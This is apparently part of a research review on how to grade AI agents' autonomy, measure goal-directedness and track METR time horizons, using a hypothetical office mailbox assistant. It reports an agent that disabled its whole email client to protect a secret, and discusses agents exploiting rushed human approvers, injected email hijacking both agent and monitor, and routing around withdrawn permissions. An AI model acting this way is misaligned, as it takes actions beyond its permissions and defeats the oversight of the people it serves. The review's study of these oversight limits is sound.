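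*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) bases its measure of autonomy on the task. Its method groups an agent's clicks and other small actions into larger steps, then derives the agent's autonomy from how complex those steps are. On this scale, an assistant might be highly autonomous at booking rooms but hardly autonomous at settling a client's complaint, even if its user played the same role in both.

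### Where the scales disagree

The next table applies three of these scales, in their original wording, to the five versions of the mailbox assistant. The efficacy rating for version A is based on plain ChatGPT-3.5, and the rating for version C is based on Claude with tools.

| Version | Feng and colleagues: user's role | Mirsky: independence | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
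| A: drafts a reply | L1 | L1 | 2 |
| B: searches, then drafts | L1 | L2, since it does the searching alone | 2 |
| C: arranges a meeting over days | L3 if it asks for preferences; L4 if it reports only when stuck | L2, or L3 if it knows when to hand back control | 3 |
| D: works through the inbox on a timer | As for C | As for C | 3 |
| E: keeps clients happy, spends money | L5 if the user can only watch; L4 if the user signs for purchases | L2, or as high as L5 if it knows its limits | 3 or 4, depending on the budget |

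Version E shows the widest gap between the two scales. If E cannot tell when a task is beyond it, and nobody in the office can intervene except by switching it off, it ranks at the top of the scale that records what the office permits but near the bottom of the one that partly records what the assistant can do.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and let them run any command on their virtual machines. The agents answered routine email by themselves and referred doubtful cases to their owners, which is roughly L4 on the scale based on the user's role. Shapira and colleagues, including Mirsky, nevertheless rated them L2 on Mirsky's scale because they could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence. One agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email client to protect a secret. A low rating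 on Mirsky's scale is therefore not reassuring, since these agents had one along with very broad permissions.

The test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an agent's level has the same problem. Evaluators first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, and rate it L5 if it passes. If it fails, they add more user involvement in each round until it succeeds. If version E bungled the accounts, it would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even if its real user could only watch. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, but this test would partly measure capability.

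C and D get the same grades on all three scales, although D starts work without a request and picks its own tasks. None of the scales has a level for who starts the work. A and B get the same grade for efficacy, even though B can read the user's private correspondence, because efficacy grades what a system can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, physical, and "mediated" environments, where "mediated" means that a human has to turn the system's output into real effects. E's payment of a bill through the bank's software doesn't clearly fit any of these, since the money is real, no human stands in between, and nothing physical moves.

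### When does the word "agent" apply?

Whether autonomy has a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A conceptual threshold is the point where the word "agent" starts to apply, a practical threshold is where some way of supervising a system stops working, and a legal threshold is where a rule starts to apply.

Autonomy can come in degrees and still have a conceptual threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that something that lacks a goal or cannot influence its environment is not an agent, so a system that scores zero on either scale does not qualify. Many ordinary words work like this. A single farm is not a town, even though nobody can say which house turns a growing settlement into one.

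A sharp threshold is hard to define. Bent excludes static expert systems, older programs that answer questions from a fixed store of rules, partly because they do not learn. Yet learning is not one of Bent's three minimum requirements, and a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot improve with experience meets all three. Bent also accepts that two systems with similar designs may fall on different sides of the threshold because of details in how they were built and deployed. *Separating Capability from Permission* leaves the boundary uncertain, since agents at its second capability level "may qualify" as AI agents, while those at the third "unequivocally" do.

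Version B is the doubtful case among the mailbox assistants. It fails Bent's first requirement because it changes nothing outside itself, whereas Chan and colleagues would rate it as slightly more agentic than A. The office can choose its precautions without resolving this disagreement, but Bent asks researchers to state which dimensions of agenticness they are studying, and to what degree.

### When does checking every action stop working?

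The practical threshold is easier to locate, because we can calculate it. Suppose that a clerk needs 30 seconds to read an action that the assistant proposes, check the background and approve or reject it. The clerk can then review 2 actions a minute. If r is the number of reviews a person can do in a minute and a is the number of actions the assistant takes, then

share of actions checked = r / a, whenever a is greater than r.

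The clerk can check 2 actions a minute, so the clerk has time to spare when the assistant takes 1 action a minute and is fully occupied when it takes 2. At 4 actions a minute the clerk can check half of them, and at 20 only 10%. At 20 a minute, the assistant takes 9,600 actions in an eight-hour day and the clerk checks 960. Checking the rest would take the clerk another 72 hours.

"It is only a matter of degree" is a poor argument against thresholds, because a continuous increase in speed can end a whole kind of oversight. Up to 2 actions a minute, the office can promise its clients that a person looks at every message before it goes out. Above that speed, one clerk can no longer keep that promise, even though the assistant may be the same model with the same tools on a faster chip.

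The office could make the assistant wait for approval, which would slow it from 20 actions a minute to 2. It could hire nine more clerks. Or the one clerk could approve all 20 at three seconds each. The last option requires no new staff and doesn't slow the assistant, so it is the one to expect. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have to rush and so consider each one less carefully. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive approver to get risky actions through. They also point out that an L4 agent that needs one easy approval to do something poses much the same risk as an L5 agent that needs none.

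The threshold depends on the reviewer and the work as much as on the assistant. If each action is a contract that takes ten minutes to read, one person falls behind at anything over six an hour, so even a slow agent can act faster than its supervisor can check. If only one action in ten matters, the clerk can keep up with 20 actions a minute by checking only the two that matter. Someone then has to sort the actions, and if the assistant does the sorting, the office depends on its judgement about what is important. If version D treats cancelling an order as routine, for example, it will never refer a cancellation to anyone.

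Past this point the office needs other methods. Shavit and colleagues suggest three: a readable record of actions for people to review afterwards, which suits actions that are easy to undo; a time limit after which the agent stops until a person authorizes it again; and a second AI system that monitors the first at machine speed. Each has limits. A monitor that uses the same model may double the running cost, and because it reads the same material, an email that hijacks the assistant could also hijack the monitor.

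### When must a rule say yes or no?

Whoever writes a rule for autonomous systems, whether a legislature or the office manager, has to draw a line somewhere, because an office about to switch on version D needs a yes-or-no answer on whether it must keep logs or appoint a supervisor. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 papers, follows Bent in treating definition and classification as the foundation of governance, because a bad definition can lead policymakers to the wrong rule. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) traces the new risks of agents to the same four graded properties as Chan and colleagues, but it still has to list a system or leave it out.

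There are good reasons not to base a threshold on autonomy alone. A rule covering every system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade at autonomy 3 or higher would include AlphaGo, which can affect nothing except a game of Go, but exempt ChatGPT-3.5, which talked to millions of people. They propose different safeguards for each dimension they grade: continuous monitoring for systems with high autonomy, safety measures and impact assessments for those that act on the physical world, and better methods of checking those with complex goals.

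A grade can also go out of date without any change to the model. New tools, a longer memory or a few million more users can change a system's profile, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask at what point an agent becomes a different one. Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the agent would need a new certificate if the developer changed either.

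A higher grade of autonomy does not always mean more danger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes tiers from T0 to T4 that depend partly on who or what takes over when the system cannot continue. It notes that a T4 system with a tested way of stopping safely may be safer than a T3 system that relies on an unreliable human.

These objections apply more to badly chosen cut-offs than to cut-offs in general. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful because drivers know it in advance and the police can measure their speed, even though 30 is not the point at which driving becomes dangerous and a careful driver at 35 may be safer than a drunk one at 25. A rule about agents also needs to be known in advance and measurable, and an exact description of a system on five dimensions may not meet either requirement.

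The financial framework shows how a cut-off can take account of the deployment. A system counts as T2 only if its approval log shows that people really consider what they approve. A vendor's own label or a setting that requires human approval is not enough. If the log shows that people accept everything by reflex, the system counts as T3. The clerk who approves 20 actions a minute would thus move version D up a tier without any change to the software. An owner also could not escape a rule just by adding an approval button, provided that someone inspects the log.

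Even then, somebody has to decide what "by reflex" means. If the test were an average of under five seconds per approval, a clerk could leave each request on the screen for six seconds and still not read it. The inspector could then slip a few obviously wrong requests into the queue and count how many the clerk approves.

A rule can also restrict a specific action regardless of the system's degree of autonomy, for example by forbidding any payment above £200 without a person's signature. This rule would apply equally to version E and to the rigid script that pays refunds overnight, and an auditor could check compliance by matching the bank statements against the signatures. However, it covers only the harms that its writers thought of. Version E could keep every payment under £200 and still promise a client a discount that the firm cannot afford.

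## How can one tell whether a system pursues a goal?

Most of the definitions and scales above assume that people can recognize when a system has a goal, which is hard in practice. The log for version D of the mailbox assistant may record an email to a supplier at seven in the morning, but a script that sends the same email every Monday would leave the same entry. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour and to which the system would act differently if reaching the goal required different actions.

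### Change the world and watch the behaviour

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it works as well as a valve, because it would do nothing if someone widened the pipe.

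They show how the test works with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets to the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides the other way on the rest. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting cheese is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse discover this over repeated trials. This swaps the chances for left and right, so the mouse should start going left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have behaved like the real one before the change, but it keeps turning right afterwards.

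Further changes to the experiment can show whether the mouse values something as an end or only as a means. If the experimenter makes the ice so bad that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from where it aims, it should aim away from the cheese. If it does, its position matters to it, though perhaps only because of the cheese. The experimenter can test this by giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese.

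The system must be able to learn about the change, and many simple systems can't. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. An engineer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the program's policy stays fixed after training and only the training process adapts to changes in the world.

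A language model's internal numbers are also fixed after training, but people can describe a change to it in words. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues therefore rank language models among the systems that can learn from others, above those that adapt only by evolution, experience or planning. An office could test version D by telling it that a supplier has stopped reading email and now takes questions through a web form. If D fills in the form, it was probably trying to get an answer. If D sends another email, it may have no such aim, or it may have overlooked the notice, so the office would need to try several changes.

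The test can also reveal goals that designers thought they had removed. One worry is that systems that recommend online content push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal to prevent this was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would probably build that model from past clicks. A change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would then change the model, and therefore the recommendations. By their test, the system would still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

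The guarantee that the method finds the right agents depends on strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice. It also fails when two agents share one goal. In one example, a robot helps a human get what the human wants, and the method merges the two into a single agent. The method might also merge an office assistant with its user if the assistant served the user perfectly.

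### How much better does the goal predict than guessing?

The causal test gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure with degrees, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG builds on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

The tester first writes down a suspected goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The method then works out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of success, from the best possible to the worst. At each level it assumes as little else as possible, by taking the most random policy that does that well on average ("maximum entropy" means maximum randomness). Finally it picks the level that best predicts the real behaviour, and compares that prediction with a guess that treats every option as equally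 likely:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln q − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here q is the predicted probability of the action the system takes, and k is the number of options. Σ sums over the decisions, E averages over the system's behaviour, and max selects the best-fitting level.

Suppose the mouse can now see the cheese, which is equally often on the left and the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. There is no ice. The best prediction is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8", and the average logarithm of its probabilities is

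0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing 50% for each side gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). With two options, this equals ln 2 minus the entropy of the mouse's behaviour.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
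| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's movements equally well in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative when a system does worse than chance would correct this. They also prove that doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

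"Measuring Goal-Directedness" describes a small experiment that applies its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), to the best policy for crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. With one goal square, the policy scored 37.8 for the goal of reaching it. With three goal squares, the best policy scored only 16.8. A larger target is easier to reach without aiming for it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour gives of a goal, so even the best possible policy can score low when the task is easy.

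### Why a thermostat scores so well

A thermostat chooses between on and off. If only one choice at each reading brings the room closer to 20 degrees, and the thermostat always makes it, it scores 0.69 nats per reading, as much as the perfect mouse. Scores add up over decisions, so a thermostat that takes a reading every minute would score about 998 nats in a day. It gets this score even though an engineer worked out the right choices, because the formula doesn't measure how a system came to make them.

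MEG covers only the conditions in which the tester observed the system, as the rewired heater shows. The thermostat makes every choice correctly under normal conditions but every choice wrongly after the rewiring. Its uncorrected score would stay at 0.69 per reading, because its choices are perfectly predictable as working against the goal. With the correction for doing worse than chance, the score would fall to −0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by measuring MEG both before and after such changes. Without making the changes, a tester can infer only a limited amount. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent in a new setting, even if a model of the world guides everything the agent does.

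Longer tasks are harder for a simple system to complete. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a system able to achieve goals that take many steps must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings, even if it often fails. It proves almost nothing about systems whose goals take a single step. A thermostat can get one reading after another right without showing any foresight, whereas a version C that can arrange all sorts of meetings over several days, despite cancellations, gives considerable evidence of it.

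To use MEG, someone also has to propose the goal. MacDermott and colleagues offer a version that searches a set of candidate goals, but someone still has to choose the set. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, anything that behaves consistently gets the maximum score, as the clockwork mouse would for the goal of turning right. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The tester therefore has to choose goals about outcomes, such as who gets the cheese, and a bad choice can hide a real goal. For example, a mouse that always heads for the warmer side, and finds cheese there half the time, scores 0 when the tester proposes cheese as the goal.

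### Do language models use the skills they have?

A system that does badly at a task may lack the skill or may not apply it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its skills would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

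Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skills would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its score is its improvement over random choices divided by the improvement its skills would allow, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skills allow.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. There were four tasks:

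- build the tallest two-block tower, which requires measuring;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which requires thinking through the combinations;
- plan those towers and also build them, while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt;
- do all of this without knowing the heights.

To estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its skills, the researchers tested each skill separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors like these to the blocks' true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

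Most models performed worse than their skills allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing as well as they could. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without doing so.

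More skilled models were not necessarily more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers but did no better than the other models in the larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement, its performance remained well below what its skill would allow.

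All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues could not evaluate the reasoning models of the time because those models kept making up the simulation's replies. The scores are therefore little evidence about current agents. The method could still be useful if the gap it measures really is a lack of goal-directedness.

There are other possible explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes competence from performance, because a model may have an ability but fail to show it when a prompt is formatted a certain way. A badly worded skill test would make the model look less skilled, and so more goal-directed, than it is. Long conversations can also make models less accurate. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length was not the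 main cause.

But that check also meant the models didn't have to divide their effort between the steps. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) suggests that models do this badly. It took science questions that each model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several into one prompt. Accuracy fell for every model, and Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions together. The paper proposes that models misjudge how much thinking to give each question. If the block-builders did the same, they were bad at dividing their effort, which is itself a missing skill. It is hard to distinguish this from a lack of motivation by behaviour alone, since a student who skimps on an exam question may be lazy or may have planned the hour badly.

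Everitt and colleagues also assessed only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Companies may train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal effectively.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the layout rather than just favouring one direction.

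When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. If so, an agent can pursue its given goal and still be drawn to things that only look like goals.

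They then trained a second program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is suggestive, but the model had only four directions to choose from, so a wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real grid also accounted for slightly more of the moves overall than the reconstructed map did. When the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer of the model, its moves did not change, so they have not yet shown that the map guides its behaviour.

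### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Each test needs someone to decide what to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable because any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Starting from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, the paper lists four choices that make up a frame: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as possible causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. If any goal counted as meaningful, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees would have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock would have the goal of rolling downhill.

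*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that looking inside the system does not help, because researchers must still decide what its internal states mean. For example, Arghal and colleagues trained their program to detect walls, open squares and goals, so it could not have detected anything else.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their own test depends on the variables and the system boundary the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the list of variables, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. Whether a thermostat passes depends on whether its designer is inside the boundary. But two experimenters who agree on the variables and the boundary should get the same result, because both can observe whether the mouse starts going left.

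MEG depends more on which alternatives the tester counts. If the tester assumes the rock in the pipe could only have been its actual size, there is only one option, and the rock's score for blocking the pipe is ln 1 = 0. If the tester treats that size as one of ten it might have had, and only that size blocks the pipe, the same rock scores ln 10, or 2.3 nats, over three times the perfect mouse's score.

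The language-model test requires the least guesswork about the goal, because the researchers tell the model what it is. They still choose how to divide the task into skills. Several models showed full goal-directedness when dividing blocks of known height but not on other tasks, so a high score on one set of skills doesn't establish that a model is goal-directed in general.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that the choice of frame is arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track, but only the second speed matters to someone about to step off. Research on agency lacks the exact rules physics has for converting between frames, but a purpose can still determine which frame to use.

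An office that runs version D wants to know what D will do when something gets in its way, so the frame should include the outcomes the office cares about and every route D could take to them. The office could withdraw D's permission to email a supplier and see whether D reports the problem, gives up, or asks a colleague to forward the message. If D asks the colleague, the office learns that closing one route does not stop D, which is true in any frame.

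## How long can AI systems now work on their own?

An agent that works its way round an obstacle takes extra steps, and every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose version C of the mailbox assistant is arranging a meeting, and one mistake, such as a misread date or an invitation to the wrong Maria, is enough to spoil it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no step affects the others, then

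chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step job 90% of the time, a 69-step job 50% of the time and a 200-step job 13% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step job. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two assistants, even though one can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

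The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can repair their mistakes. If C proposes the wrong date, a puzzled reply may alert it to the error. An assistant that makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and corrects half of them has an effective error rate of 0.5%, which gives it an even chance of completing a 138-step task. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a client's file to a competitor, and some make later steps harder, such as saving the wrong date in the assistant's notes.

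### From steps to minutes

Steps are an awkward unit, because one command can do the work of ten clicks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that this gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive element. If h is the length of task, in human minutes, that the agent completes half the time, then

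chance of success on a task of t minutes = 2^(−t/h)

On this model, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third (0.32 times) as long as those it completes half the time.

Checking that prediction requires tasks of known length. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has built the best-known collection, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that people complete in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI model in a harness then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.

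METR fits a curve to each model's results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For GPT-5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so the model should still complete some tasks that are much longer than its 50% horizon.

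The table compares Ord's prediction with METR's figures. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 appear in a comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the other two are METR's estimates as of February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 77 sec | 37 sec |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
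| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The prediction is too high every time, by a factor of more than four for Opus 4.6. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and a later summary puts that model's 50% horizon closer to 12 hours, but the prediction would still be too high. Ord has since dropped the hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

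Zhao shows that the curves cannot establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent might have a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest, with a constant risk of failure within each task. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would then be about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of roughly six to one. Its success rate falls below 80% within minutes because it fails many of the hard tasks, then stays near 50% for a long time because it still completes most of the easy ones.

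Real results do look like a mixture. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because METR calculates both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) points out that improving on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

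Repeated runs of the same task help separate the explanations. At the 50% horizon, two runs would both succeed 25% of the time if all tasks of that length were equally hard, and 50% of the time if the model always solved half of them and never solved the others. Inferring how risk changes during a task also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The p in the first formula therefore depends on the length of the whole job, and an office that tested version C on short errands would overestimate how well it would do on long ones.

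### From two seconds to a working week

METR first reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster growth among models released since 2023, with the horizon doubling every 131 days.

The tasks then became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks,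 a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new task suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours in August 2025. Faisal also reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace.

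### How solid are the numbers?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

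This mostly changes the estimates for older models, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. More importantly, they warn that the longest tasks in the data they used take a person about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises as steadily beyond that point. If it levels off again, a small gain in ability could add days to a model's horizon.

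The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

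Estimates for individual models are even less precise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January task suite narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours. It also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered an estimate for GPT-4 by 57%, mainly because the tasks had changed.

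Critics disagree about whether METR's estimates are too high or too low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to the fixed 50% standard because people also fail more often on long tasks. It instead measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the January data and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different predictions. The rapid growth so far is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, but neither is a safe basis for predicting the horizon several years ahead.

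Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR applied its method to nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found broadly similar growth rates but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly applies to some work. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, cite METR's finding that the time a person needs to understand a video poorly predicts whether an AI system will succeed.

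### Work that a program cannot mark

Most of METR's tasks have results that a program can check, and so do many of the tasks companies train their models on. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Software tests supply one in seconds, but a laboratory may wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

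The November suite includes some work of that kind. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. That is a demanding standard, and many human proposals would presumably fail it too. Still, the result fits what METR saw in June, when Mythos 5 solved very hard software problems but, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

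Even in programming, AI work that passes the tests is not always good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions.

Companies have begun to publish results on how AI agents perform in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines agents in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If an agent had a time horizon of a working week and its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's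 does, it would be expected to complete nearly nine in ten three-hour tasks. Judgment cannot fully explain the shortfall, since a program can test inference code.

To measure the gap, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the models' general benchmark scores to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's tasks. The estimates are 33 times the horizon observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the one observed inside Google. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because METR did not measure the estimated horizons itself and because some real requests may be impossible to fulfil. If more than one in five were impossible, no system could reach 80% at any length. The gap is probably still large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its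 employees.

### What a time horizon leaves out

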